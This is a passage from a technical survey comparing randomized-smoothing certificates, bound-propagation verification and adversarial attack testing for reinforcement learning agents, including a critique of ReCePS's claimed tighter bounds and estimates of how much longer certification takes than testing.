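*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) replaces the sum over thresholds with an optimization problem. An attack makes some episodes more likely and others less likely. Let z be the factor by which the attack multiplies an episode's probability, and J the episode's return. The average return under attack is then E[z × J], with the average taken over noisy episodes without an attacker. The attacker wants z to be large for episodes with low returns, but the noise limits how much z can vary between episodes.

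ReCePS measures the unevenness with an f-divergence, E[f(z)], where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The perturbation budget determines a limit D on this quantity, and the certificate is the solution to

minimize E[z × J], subject to z ≥ 0, E[z] = 1 and E[f(z)] ≤ D.

This has one unknown for every possible episode, which is far too many. But the problem is convex, so it has an equivalent form with only two unknowns, ν and η:

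maximize η − νD − ν × E[f*((η − J)/ν)], with ν > 0,

where f*(y) is the largest value of xy − f(x) for any x ≥ 0.

Any ν and η give a valid lower bound, and the best pair gives the highest one. ReCePS can therefore choose the pair using 1,000 episodes, then estimate the average in the formula from 10,000 new ones, with an allowance for sampling error. If the first batch leads to a poor choice, the bound is lower but still valid.

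Mu and colleagues compared their method with that of Kumar and colleagues in CartPole and Freeway at 99% confidence. They report higher guarantees at larger budgets, especially in Freeway, and give a proof that their bound is always at least as good.

### Can the bound really be tighter?

There is reason to doubt this, because a simple game can reach the bound of Kumar and colleagues at all thresholds at once. In this game, the return depends only on the first number of the first noisy observation, and falls as that number rises. If the attacker adds B to that number, then for every threshold r, the share of episodes scoring at least r falls from its original value p_r to exactly Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_r) − B/σ). *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* uses the same kind of worst case, a score that falls in steps along the direction of the attack, to show that the sum over thresholds is tight.

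Choosing how the return falls can give this artificial game the same distribution of returns as any real agent. ReCePS uses only the returns, so any guarantee it gives the real agent must also hold in the artificial game. Even with unlimited episodes and a threshold at every possible score, its guarantee can therefore at best equal the sum over thresholds.

ReCePS can also give a weaker guarantee than the thresholds do. For ℓ2 attacks, it uses the hockey-stick divergence, which only limits how far the factors z exceed a chosen level λ. This allows some combinations of factors that no attacker within the budget could produce. For the invented agent with scores from 0 to 3, the best choice of λ gives a guarantee of 1.89, the same as using the average alone, while the thresholds give 2.06.

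A valid gain would have to come from how a method handles finite data. Such a gain is unlikely in Freeway, because its scores are a few whole numbers and placing a threshold at each one loses no information. Both methods also start from the same allowance for sampling error, √(ln(2/α)/(2m)), which is about 1.6% for m = 10,000 episodes at 99% confidence (α = 0.01).

The proof of the claim also has a gap. It applies Jensen's inequality, which requires weights that add up to 1, but it uses the probabilities of reaching each threshold as the weights. For the invented agent, these are 1, 0.99, 0.90 and 0.50, which add up to 3.39.

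*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning*, the version that Mu, Marcolino and colleagues published at the AAAI conference, contains the same argument and several other problems:

- The symbol ε stands for both the perturbation budget and the divergence limit D. With σ = 0.2, λ = 1 and a budget of 0.2, the correct limit is 0.38. Using 0.2 instead would make the certificate too high.
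- For ℓ1 attacks, where the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, the formula for the limit is 2Φ(ε/2σ² − 1). This gives 0.32 when there is no attack at all. The correct formula is 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1.
- One condition for ℓ1 attacks involves the smallest return, without specifying whether this means the smallest possible return or the smallest in the sample. Only the first is safe. With the second, an agent that scored 200 in every sampled episode would get a guarantee of 200 against any attacker, which is the same mistake as certifying the cat photograph from 100 unanimous votes.
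- The algorithm adds up the terms for the M episodes when it should average them. This affects only the choice of ν and η, so it can lower the bound but not make it false.
- The confidence statement has its inequality the wrong way round, which looks like a misprint.

The errors in the printed formulas may not be in the code. But confusing the budget with the limit or taking the smallest return from the sample would raise the certificates, so either error in the code could produce an apparent gain. Until someone settles these points and repeats the comparison, the sum over thresholds is the safer choice for ℓ2 budgets. It also covers ℓ1 budgets of the same size, because the ℓ2 length of a change is never greater than its ℓ1 length.

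ReCePS adds a new way to certify agents against attackers who change the agent's actions directly. Adding noise to the observations doesn't help against these attackers, so the agent sometimes takes its worst action on purpose, in both training and use. Mu and colleagues certified CartPole agents that did this with probability 0.16 or 0.3 at each step, against attackers who could change up to 10 actions in an episode.

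## The case for bounding the network instead of sampling

The agent's owner has the network's weights and can use them to calculate a bound on how far the outputs can move when the inputs change a little. For a small network, this takes only a few times as long as one forward pass. Unlike smoothing, which only needs to run the network, this method doesn't require the agent to act on noisy observations, and its bound can't be false because of an unlucky sample.

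These methods usually limit the attacker differently, allowing every number in the observation to change by up to ε (the ℓ∞ norm). Changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 game image by 1/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 norm of 0.33, so a smoothing certificate with a radius of 0.1 doesn't cover that attack. But a bound for 1/255 doesn't cover an attacker who changes a single pixel by 0.1.

### Interval bounds

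Interval bound propagation replaces every number in the network with a range that is sure to contain it. Take a tiny network with one input x and two neurons, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 1). The function max(0, z) is the ReLU, a very common building block of neural networks. The output, h₁ − h₂, is the value of some action. The observation reads 1, and the attacker may have changed it by up to 1, so the true x lies between 0 and 2. Then:

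- h₁ lies between 0 and 2.
- x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.
- The output lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

The output equals x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1, so its true range is only 0 to 1. The interval is too wide because it allows h₁ = 0 together with h₂ = 1, which no single x can produce. Suppose the agent's only other action always has a value of −0.5. Then no attacker within the budget can change the decision, but the interval bound is too loose to prove this.

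A layer with weights W and biases b turns a range with centre c and half-width e into one with centre Wc + b and half-width |W|e, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU then applies to both ends of the range. Interval bounds therefore take about as much computation as two forward passes.

The ranges become looser with depth. Suppose two numbers each lie between −1 and 1, and every layer rotates the pair by 45 degrees. After one layer, each number lies within ±1.41. After two layers, the pair has rotated by 90 degrees, so each number is again within ±1, but the interval bound is ±2. After ten layers, the bound is ±32, while the true range is still ±1.

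Large inputs add to the problem. If a neuron has weights of ±0.01, an attacker can move it by up to 0.04ε in CartPole, which has four inputs, but by up to about 71ε in an image of 7,056 pixels. An attacker can push any one neuron that far, but the interval calculation also allows for all the neurons reaching their limits at once, which no single image can cause.

### Linear bounds

A tighter method, linear relaxation, keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. Sums and multiplications by fixed weights stay exact, so the rotating layers would cause no error at all. Only the ReLU needs an approximation, and only when its input z can be either negative or positive. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

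u/(u − l) × z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u/(u − l) × (z − l).

In the two-neuron example, h₂ lies between 0.5(x − 1) and 0.5x. The output, x − h₂, is therefore at least 0.5x, which is never below 0, and at most 0.5x + 0.5, which is never above 1.5. The range of 0 to 1.5 is still too wide, but it proves that the attacker can't make the agent prefer an action worth −0.5.

The gap between the two lines is −ul/(u − l), which is 0.5 for a range of ±1 and 1 for a range of ±2. A larger budget widens this gap and also increases the number of neurons whose inputs could be either negative or positive, so the bounds can loosen faster than the budget grows.

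Tracing each neuron's lines back to the input takes roughly (m − 1)n/2 times as many multiplications as a forward pass for a network with m hidden layers of n neurons and n inputs, or 32 times as many for two layers of 64. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured smaller ratios on one desktop processor. The time per decision rose from 0.24 to 0.68 milliseconds in CartPole, with two layers of 4 neurons, and from 0.30 to 1.85 milliseconds in a collision-avoidance task, with two layers of 64 neurons and a short observation. They expect the time to grow in proportion to the size of the network, but the number of multiplications suggests that it grows faster.

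### Exact answers by splitting

Splitting each undecided neuron into two cases makes the bound exact. In the example, h₂ is 0 when x is below 1, so the output is x. When x is above 1, the output is always 1. The two cases give the true range, 0 to 1. But k undecided neurons can require 2^k cases, which is about a trillion for k = 40. Branch-and-bound methods avoid many of these by calculating linear bounds for each case and splitting it further only if the bounds are inconclusive.

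Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, report that bound-based tools outperformed exact solvers on small reinforcement learning policies as the number of properties to check grew. The difference is largest when the task is to find every input that leads to an unsafe action. For an aircraft collision-avoidance policy, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while PREMAP, which uses linear bounds, found 91% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds. RF-ProVe, which also uses sampling and so gives up certainty, found about the same share in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

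### Choosing the action with the best guaranteed value

CARRL, an algorithm by Everett and colleagues, uses linear bounds to choose actions. At each step, it calculates a lower bound on each action's value over all the true states that could have produced the observation. It then takes the action with the highest lower bound.

The lower bound has a simple formula. If the linear function A·s + Γ lies below the network's output for every state s within the budget, the guaranteed value is

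A·s_obs + Γ − Σ εᵢ|Aᵢ|,

where s_obs is the observation and εᵢ is the largest change to its i-th number. The budget can differ between sensors, and can be zero for a number that the attacker cannot touch.

Suppose action 1 has a value between 0.2 and 0.9, and action 2 has a value between 0.4 and 0.7. CARRL takes action 2. The best action in the true state is worth at most 0.9 and action 2 is worth at least 0.4, so CARRL certifies that the agent gives up at most 0.5.

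The certificate covers the network's estimates of value, which may be wrong. Everett and colleagues assume that training has found the true optimal values, but acknowledge that in practice it only comes close. If the estimates were known to be within α of the truth, one could widen the bounds by α, but nobody knows α for a typical trained network. Even perfect values would not certify the return, because they are the returns expected when the agent sees the true state and plays optimally from the next step on. An attacker who keeps interfering can push the return below the guaranteed value.

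When attacked in CartPole, CARRL still scored 200, while the ordinary agent's average return fell from 200 to 105. The attacker could change each of the four numbers the agent observes by 0.075, which for the pole's angle is over a third of the tilt that ends the run. CARRL was set to guard against changes of 0.1. The attack used a single gradient step and targeted the ordinary agent's choices, so an attack designed for CARRL might do more damage.

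In the collision-avoidance task, where the attacker changed only the other agent's apparent position, guarding against larger errors reduced collisions. But the reward fell sharply once the guarded error exceeded about 0.2, and at 2.0 the agent ran away and never reached its goal. Loose bounds were part of the reason. In one state with a large error budget ε, the lowest value found by trying many positions was 0.3, while the guaranteed minimum was 0.16. The looseness hardly mattered for small budgets, because a slower and tighter method chose the same action at over 99% of steps when ε was below 0.1.

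For Pong, Everett and colleagues didn't need bounds. Their attacker could only move the ball down in the image by a whole number of pixels, up to 7, so the agent could evaluate all eight possible original images and take the action with the best worst case. This takes eight forward passes and gives an exact answer for this attacker, but it doesn't cover any other change to the image.

### One pessimistic episode

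RadialRL, the training method behind the robust Freeway agent in CROP's experiments, penalises overlap between the interval bounds of good and bad actions. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, introduced it together with Greedy Worst-Case Reward, a quick substitute for a tree search like CROP-LoRE's. The greedy method plays a single episode as follows:

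1. At each step, calculate interval bounds on the value of every action.
2. List every action whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound. These are the actions that an attacker might be able to force.
3. Take the listed action with the lowest value, and continue from the state it leads to.

An episode of H steps needs only H bound calculations. For 500 steps, these take roughly as much computation as 1,000 forward passes, plus 500 passes for the ordinary values. S-DQN's per-action certificates would take 50,000 passes. The exhaustive version, Absolute Worst-Case Reward, tries every listed action at every step and has the same exponential worst case as CROP-LoRE.

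The greedy method loses the guarantee because its score is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the worst case. The score can be too high. Suppose the attacker might be able to force action A, worth 4, or action B, worth 6. After A the attacker can do no more harm, and the return is 4. After B it can force another mistake that reduces the return to 0. The greedy method chooses A and gives a score of 4, while the exhaustive search gives 0. The greedy score can also be too low, because loose bounds may include actions that no attacker could force. The exhaustive score is a true lower bound if the policy and the environment are both deterministic.

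Oikarinen and colleagues compared the two methods on whether an agent scored within the first 80 frames of Freeway. The methods agreed completely at three perturbation sizes. At two others, they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes, and the greedy method was too optimistic in the other three. This is encouraging, but the test was short and had only two possible outcomes.

On full Atari games, with a budget of 1/255 per pixel, the average scores over 20 episodes included:

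| Agent and game | No attack | Attack test | Greedy worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning, Pong | 21 | −21 | −21 |
| A3C without robust training, Pong | 21 | 21 | −21 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method, RoadRunner | 45,870 | 44,300 | 0 |
| RadialRL, RoadRunner | 44,495 | 44,445 | 45,770 |
| RadialRL, BankHeist | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,345 |

The Pong agent trained with A3C, another reinforcement learning algorithm, won every point under attack, even when the attacker had three times the budget. Yet it got the worst possible greedy score, which suggests that the interval bounds were too loose for this agent. RadialRL's agents do well on both measures because their training kept the bounds tight.

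That training is fairly quick. RadialRL took 17 hours for an Atari agent, including the standard training that came first, compared with 35 for Zhang and colleagues' method. On ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, it took 8 hours, compared with 4 for standard training. In the ProcGen game Fruitbot, the robust agent scored 25.8 on the full range of levels under an attack of 5/255, and the standard agent scored 8.5. RadialRL also raised a simulated walking robot's return under an attack of 0.15 from 670 to 3,895. The Fruitbot and walking robot results come from attack tests. The greedy method doesn't work for the walking robot because it requires a finite list of actions.

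### Bounding whole episodes with a learned model

To bound the return in continuous control, one also has to know how the environment responds to each action. CAROL, which Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023) present in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, trains a second network to predict the next state and reward. Abstract interpretation means calculating with sets of values, here boxes with one interval per number. For each starting state, CAROL repeats these steps:

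1. Widen the box of possible true states by ε to get the possible observations.
2. Pass that box through the policy to get the possible actions.
3. Pass the possible states and actions through the learned model, and widen the predicted states to allow for the model's error.
4. Add the lowest possible reward to the total.

Yang and colleagues give a two-step example. The state starts at 1, the action equals the observation, and both the reward and the next state equal the state plus the action. The example includes random noise, which averages out. The attacker can change each observation by up to 0.5. The first action therefore lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so the first reward and the next state lie between 1.5 and 2.5. The second action then lies between 1 and 3, and the second reward between 2.5 and 5.5. The return is guaranteed to be at least 1.5 + 2.5 = 4, compared with 6 without an attack.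 An attacker who always subtracts 0.5 reduces the return to exactly 4, so the bound is tight.

Boxes give much looser bounds when the agent corrects its own errors, as most controllers do. Suppose the state lies within ±0.1, the action is −0.5 times the state, and the next state is the state plus the action. The true next state lies within ±0.05. The box calculation adds ±0.1 and ±0.05 and gets ±0.15, because it ignores that the action depends on the state. After ten steps, the true range is about ±0.0001 and the box is ±5.8.

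The experiments used four simulated robots, Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. Yang and colleagues trained the agents against perturbations of 0.05 or 0.075 but certified them at only 1/255, or about 0.004, because the errors build up quickly. Even then, CAROL could no longer give good bounds at 10 steps for Ant and 20 for HalfCheetah, while a normal episode in these tasks lasts up to 1,000 steps. When attacked with perturbations as large as those used in training, the Ant agent scored an average of 5,362, compared with 406 for the same base algorithm without robust training. CAROL's training took about twice as long per step as the base algorithm's.

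The learned model brings sampling error back. With probability at least 1 − δ, the theorem guarantees

worst-case return ≥ R̂ − √(V/(Nδ)) − (1 − (1 − δ_E)^T) × C.

R̂ is the average bound over N simulated episodes, V is the variance of those bounds, and T is the horizon in steps. δ_E is the chance that the model's error exceeds its allowance, and C limits the damage if it does. At 95% confidence and with the 25 starting states used in the experiments, the second term is 0.89 standard deviations. With the δ_E of 0.1 that Yang and colleagues used, the factor in front of C is 0.65 at 10 steps and 0.88 at 20, and C itself can grow exponentially with the horizon. Their reported certified results are R̂ without these deductions. They also estimated the model's error from states that random policies visited, so the error could be larger in other states.

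### How far verification has moved

Engineers often know the equations of motion for a car or an aircraft, in which case they do not need a learned model. A verifier can try to prove that every trajectory from a set of starting states reaches a goal and avoids unsafe states. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that the exact set of reachable states is intractable to compute when the motion is nonlinear and the controller is a neural network. Tools therefore compute a slightly larger set at each step.

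CLIPPER, a tool by Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, can carry linear bounds from one step to the next. In the self-correcting example, this would keep the connection between state and action and give the exact answer. Where the bounds are still too loose, CLIPPER splits neurons or ranges of states. Its authors compared it with five other tools, including CORA, which uses more flexible shapes than boxes, and OVERTVerify, an older tool that hands the problem to an integer-programming solver:

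| Problem | Numbers in the state | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | OVERTVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60 s | 111 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79 s | 13 s | 16,348 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | failed | unsupported |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865 s | 265 s | unsupported |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | failed | failed | unsupported |

CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 problems in the full comparison, and no other tool solved either of the remaining two. Verifying fifty steps is therefore feasible for some systems with four to six state variables. But these problems vary the starting state and sometimes the forces on the system, while the controller always sees the true state. An attacker who falsified the controller's readings would add new uncertainty at every step. The tools also prove that a system stays safe or reaches a goal, which doesn't directly bound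 the return.

The networks are often small as well. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) analyses a controller with two layers of 32 neurons, or about 1,300 weights, over 10 steps covering one second of motion. Oikarinen and colleagues bounded Atari networks with about three million weights, but only one decision at a time. Marzari and colleagues list long horizons, policies with memory, and transformers (the architecture behind large language models) among the open problems.

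## The case for testing without certificates

Long episodes, policies with memory and transformers are open problems for verification, but not for testing, which only requires running the agent. A test can also measure the agent exactly as it will be deployed, while a smoothing certificate applies only to an agent that acts on noisy observations. Sun and colleagues added noise with σ = 0.1 to the observations of a robustly trained Pong agent, and its score fell from 21, the maximum, to −21, the minimum. The noisy agent could still be certified, but it plays too badly to be useful. Putting S-DQN's denoiser in front of the same network brought the score back to 21, but the operator then has to train and deploy a different agent.

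Tests can also cover faults that the proofs leave out. A proof about small errors in observations doesn't cover a motor that responds late, a slippery floor, or a large but plausible change to an image. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), for example, excludes changes made by diffusion models, a type of image generator, when they exceed the perturbation budget.

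Tests also usually require less computation. Fifty episodes of 1,000 steps take 50,000 forward passes. An attack test takes more, and how many more depends on how the attacker chooses its perturbations.

### Attacks computed from gradients

The simplest attacks use the gradient, which measures how strongly each number in the observation affects the network's output. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library and benchmark, traces attacks on reinforcement learning agents back to Huang and colleagues, who used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It changes every number in the observation s by the full budget ε:

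false observation = s + ε × sign(∇L(s)),

where L is a loss that rises as the agent's preferred action becomes less attractive.

Suppose a CartPole agent pushes right whenever 0.5x + v + 10θ + 2ω is positive, where x and v are the cart's position and velocity, and θ and ω are the pole's angle and angular velocity. The sum is now 0.2. With ε = 0.02, the attacker subtracts 0.02 from each of these four values. This lowers the sum by 0.02 × 13.5 = 0.27, to −0.07, so the agent pushes left.

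Because this sum is linear, no attack within the budget can lower it further. A neural network is nonlinear, so the best direction can change as the input changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and moves the input back inside the budget if a step has taken it outside.

Each gradient takes a forward pass and a backward pass, which require about the same amount of computation. FGSM therefore adds the equivalent of about two forward passes per step of the episode, and PGD with ten iterations adds about 20. A 500-step episode under that PGD attack takes the equivalent of about 10,500 forward passes, compared with 500 without an attack.

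Zhang and colleagues adapt this idea to continuous actions with two attacks. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack searches for the perturbation that changes the agent's action the most. Robust Sarsa first trains its own estimate of how good each action is, then uses gradients to push the agent towards a bad one.

### Attackers that learn

Attacks like FGSM and PGD try to cause a mistake at the current step, even if a different mistake would do more harm later. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning can plan ahead. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* trains one as follows:

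1. The attacker's network reads the true state s and proposes a change Δ.
2. The algorithm clips s + Δ so that it stays within the budget.
3. The agent acts on the false observation, and the environment responds.
4. If the agent earns a reward r, the attacker earns −r.
5. After a batch of steps, PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, updates the attacker's network.

When the agent's policy is fixed, finding the worst-case attacker is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. A trained attacker network only approximates the optimal solution, so the test gives no guarantee. The method requires neither the agent's weights nor its gradients.

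The study attacked four simulated robots without robust training. These are their average returns over 50 episodes:

| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,167 | 4,472 | 7,117 | 5,687 |
| Random noise | 2,101 | 3,007 | 5,486 | 5,261 |
| MAD | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,836 | 1,759 |
| Robust Sarsa | 794 | 1,336 | 489 | 268 |
| Learned attacker | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |

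The learned attacker made HalfCheetah and Ant move backwards, so their returns became negative. Random noise with the same budget of 0.15 per number hardly affected Ant, because random changes to the 111 numbers it observes partly cancel. If all the numbers mattered equally in a linear policy, an attacker who chose the sign of every change would have about 18 times the typical effect of uniform random noise.

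Once trained, the attacker adds one forward pass per step, less than FGSM adds. Training it takes far more computation. If training takes 2 million steps, as many as Sun and colleagues used to train their walking agents, the attacker and the agent together need 4 million forward passes, plus the computation for updating the attacker.

One attacker is rarely enough, because an agent can look robust only because the attacker is badly tuned. The study used hundreds of attackers against each agent, including many versions of Robust Sarsa, and reported the lowest return. A test this thorough can need more computation than a certificate. Training 100 attackers at 4 million passes each would take 400 million passes, while a return certificate from 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps takes 10 million.

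Sun and colleagues trained 15 agents with each method but ran the learned attacks only on the median agent, because attacking all 15 would have taken too much computation. *WMAttack* (2026), which tests agents that plan with a learned model of the world, searches for attack settings within a limited budget.

Reporting the lowest of many averages also exaggerates the damage a little. In the Ant experiment, the learned attacker's average has a standard error of about 60. With that error, the lowest average among 100 equally strong attackers would typically be about 150 points too low by chance. Rerunning the attacker with the lowest average on new episodes removes this bias.

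### Certifying a failure rate with 45 episodes

Some operators worry less about attackers than about ordinary faults. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an acceptance test for agents that a customer can run but not inspect, such as a vendor's controller for mobile-phone antennas. An episode counts as a failure if the agent misses its goal or exceeds a safety limit. Both conditions matter, because one agent controlling a simulated ant missed its goal in only 1.5% of episodes but exceeded the safety limit in 99.8%.

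The number of episodes needed comes from a short calculation. If the agent fails with probability p and the episodes are independent, the chance of N successes in a row is (1 − p)^N. To certify a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence, the test has to be long enough that an agent with a 5% failure rate would get through without a failure at most 10% of the time:

0.95^N ≤ 0.10, so N ≥ ln(0.10)/ln(0.95) = 44.9.

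Forty-five failure-free episodes are therefore enough, however large the network is and however many numbers it observes. If some episodes fail, the test has to be longer:

| Failures | Episodes needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 184 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 538 | 3.7% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

These figures come from the Clopper–Pearson bound, which smoothing also uses for vote shares. The closer the observed rate is to 5%, the more episodes it takes to show that the true rate is below 5%.

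The tester has to choose the number of episodes in advance. GS and colleagues suggest starting small and adding episodes while certification still looks feasible, but this weakens the guarantee unless the tester corrects for the repeated checks. Suppose a tester stops and passes the agent if it has no failures after 45 episodes, at most one after 77, or at most two after 105. An agent that fails 5% of the time would pass with a probability of about 18%, compared with about 10% for any one of these checks alone.

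GS and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each agent and each combination of sensor and action noise. They also changed the mass and friction of a simulated car by 25%, rearranged its surroundings and delayed its actions by up to five steps. The car's most safety-focused agent tolerated some random variation in its dynamics but was unreliable when its actions were delayed.

The guarantee covers only the disturbances in the test, at the rates at which they occurred, so it doesn't cover an attacker who looks for the worst one. CORE-RL includes bounded noise that it calls adversarial, but this noise doesn't use the agent's gradients and did little harm. In a task where a robot had to reach a goal, the best agent failed in 2.9% of episodes both without noise and with "adversarial" sensor noise of 0.06. With ordinary Gaussian sensor noise of 0.05, it failed in 39%. The two noise levels may be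 on different scales, but the low failure rate under "adversarial" noise is no evidence that the agent could resist a real attacker.

The guarantee on average reward was also much less useful than the one on failures. The same agent averaged a reward of 22, but the guaranteed lower bound on its average was −278. The bound subtracts an allowance proportional to the range of possible rewards, and the figures imply an assumed range of about 20,000.

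### When a weak attack makes an agent look safe

The main objection to relying on attack tests is that a robust agent and a weak attack can give the same result. Sun and colleagues showed this by attacking S-DQN in three Atari games, first with standard PGD and then with a version designed for smoothed agents. Both could change every pixel by up to 0.05, and each figure is an average over five episodes:

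| Game | No attack | Standard PGD | Smoothed Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 |
| RoadRunner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 |

Standard PGD reduced the reward by 23.6% on average, and the Smoothed Attack by 61.8%. (For Pong, the percentages count from the lowest possible score, −21.) The effects varied widely between games. Pong hardly changed, and standard PGD had already done serious damage in RoadRunner. Freeway shows most clearly the risk of testing with standard PGD alone, which would have made the agent seem almost immune.

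Standard PGD computes its gradient at one exact observation, but S-DQN takes a vote over 100 noisy copies, so a change that fools the network at that observation may fail on most of the copies. The Smoothed Attack adds fresh noise at each iteration before it computes the gradient, which favours changes that work across the noisy copies. It uses one noisy copy per iteration, so it takes hardly more computation than standard PGD. The first test was misleading because the attack didn't fit the agent, and more iterations of the same attack might not have helped.

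Sun and colleagues found that designing the attack for smoothing made no significant difference against S-PPO, their smoothed agent for continuous actions. Learned attackers aren't always the strongest. PA-AD learns a direction of attack and then uses a gradient step to carry it out. In Freeway, S-DQN scored 13.0 against PA-AD even when the attack was adapted to smoothing, about twice its score under the Smoothed Attack. A tester can't know in advance which attack will be strongest, so a careful test has to include several.

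Agents trained to be robust can have the same problem. A 2023 study by Korkmaz, cited in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025), found that agents trained with the methods of Zhang and colleagues and of Oikarinen and colleagues were still vulnerable to certain perturbations whose directions don't depend on the agent's policy.

The Smoothed Attack didn't break any certificate. In Freeway, S-DQN had a certified return of 28 against changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.005 per step. Changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 image by 0.05 gives a length of 4.2, 840 times as large. The certificate therefore didn't cover attacks of the size that Sun and colleagues tested.

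### Do certificates make a system secure?

Mangal and colleagues defend certification because it ends what they call a cat-and-mouse game, in which researchers repeatedly propose defences that others break with new attacks. A certificate covers every attack within its budget, including future ones. For classifiers, they prove that accuracy under any such attack is at least the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified. The proof assumes that inputs with different true labels are at least twice the budget apart.

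They also prove that a certificate can protect a deployed classifier, for the same reason that it can protect the warehouse robot. If the system accepts only inputs whose certified radius is at least the attacker's budget, no attack can have changed the label of an accepted input.

Cullen and colleagues argue in their 2025 position paper that a certificate doesn't show whether an attacker has already changed the input. For example, an altered photograph of a cat can receive the label "dog" and a valid certificate for that label.

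Both results are correct, because they make different assumptions about the attacker. Suppose the system accepts only photographs with a radius of at least 0.5. If the attacker changes the label from "cat" to "dog" with a change of length 0.4, the radius for "dog" can't exceed 0.4, so the system rejects the photograph. If the attacker can make a change of length 3, the altered photograph may be far enough from any photograph labelled "cat" to get a radius of 1, and the system accepts it. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds when the attacker's limit is known, but they object that real attackers don't have to respect that limit.

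Mangal and colleagues had already replied to this objection in 2023. They consider resistance to small changes a minimum requirement, since a system that fails under tiny changes isn't safe in a security-critical setting. The same methods can cover some larger changes, for example by limiting the angle of a rotation instead of the change in each pixel. They also doubt that anyone can formally define "looks the same to a person". If a second network judged similarity, an attacker could fool both networks at once.

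Cullen and colleagues accept that even a limited certificate can improve security. But they expect people to read "guaranteed" as full protection and neglect other defences, which would make certificates "security theatre". They support this prediction mainly with an analogy to privacy guarantees, which companies can use as advertising, and give no example of a certificate that caused someone to drop a defence. They also give a more concrete technical warning that an attacker who can see the certified radii knows where not to search, so they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

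Mangal and colleagues defend certification, but they think it is mainly useful for networks trained to be easy to certify, and they consider sampling too slow for checking inputs while the system is running. They add that an attacker can deliberately make the check fail, so that the system keeps rejecting inputs and becomes less useful.

Cullen and colleagues' criticism doesn't make testing alone a safe choice. They also reject defences built against known attacks, because an attacker needs to find only one route that the defender missed. An attack test with a small perturbation budget, like a certificate with that budget, doesn't cover larger changes, and it can also miss attacks within the budget. The advantage of testing is that a tester can add a delayed motor or a redrawn image without first proving a new theorem.

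## How many times longer certification takes

Certifying an agent by sampling takes roughly 20 to 50 times as long as testing it. But the ratio depends heavily on the test, and in published experiments it ranges from about 1 to well over 1,000.

### Where a factor of 20 to 50 comes from

For a return certificate, the ratio is

(certification episodes × time per noisy episode) / (test episodes × time per test episode).

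Policy smoothing adds noise to each observation but no extra forward passes, so a noisy episode takes about as long as an ordinary one with the same number of steps. The ratio of certification time to testing time is therefore about the number of certification episodes divided by the number of test episodes. Certifying with 10,000 episodes takes about 20 times as long as testing with 500, and about 50 times as long as testing with 200.

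A careful tester might well run 200 to 500 episodes. If an agent wins half its games, 200 games are enough to estimate its win rate to within about 7 percentage points at 95% confidence, and 500 games to within about 4. Estimating it to within 1 point would take about 10,000 games, and the ratio of certification time to testing time would then be 1.

For per-action certificates, the ratio is

(step time + sampling time) / step time,

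where the step time covers one ordinary decision and its execution, and the sampling time covers the noisy copies. Wu and colleagues needed at least 2 seconds for 10,000 copies. If an ordinary step takes 100 milliseconds, the ratio is 2.1/0.1 = 21. If it takes 40 milliseconds, the ratio is 2.04/0.04 = 51.

The two ranges are similar only by coincidence, since one calculation depends on the size of the test and the other on the speed of the agent. Both are illustrations, and neither shows that certification generally takes 20 to 50 times as long.

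Steps of 40 to 100 milliseconds would suit a robot that makes 10 to 25 decisions per second. Simulated games run much faster. When Kumar and colleagues ran Freeway, 250 steps took 1.35 seconds, or 5.4 milliseconds per step, which makes the ratio far larger:

| Step time | 10,000 copies in 2 s | 10,000 copies in 9 s | 100 copies in 0.02 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms (slow robot) | 21 | 91 | 1.2 |
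| 40 ms (faster robot) | 51 | 226 | 1.5 |
| 5.4 ms (simulated Freeway) | 371 | 1,668 | 4.7 |

The 9 seconds is the slowest time Wu and colleagues report. The last column assumes that 100 copies, the number S-DQN uses, take a hundredth of the faster time.

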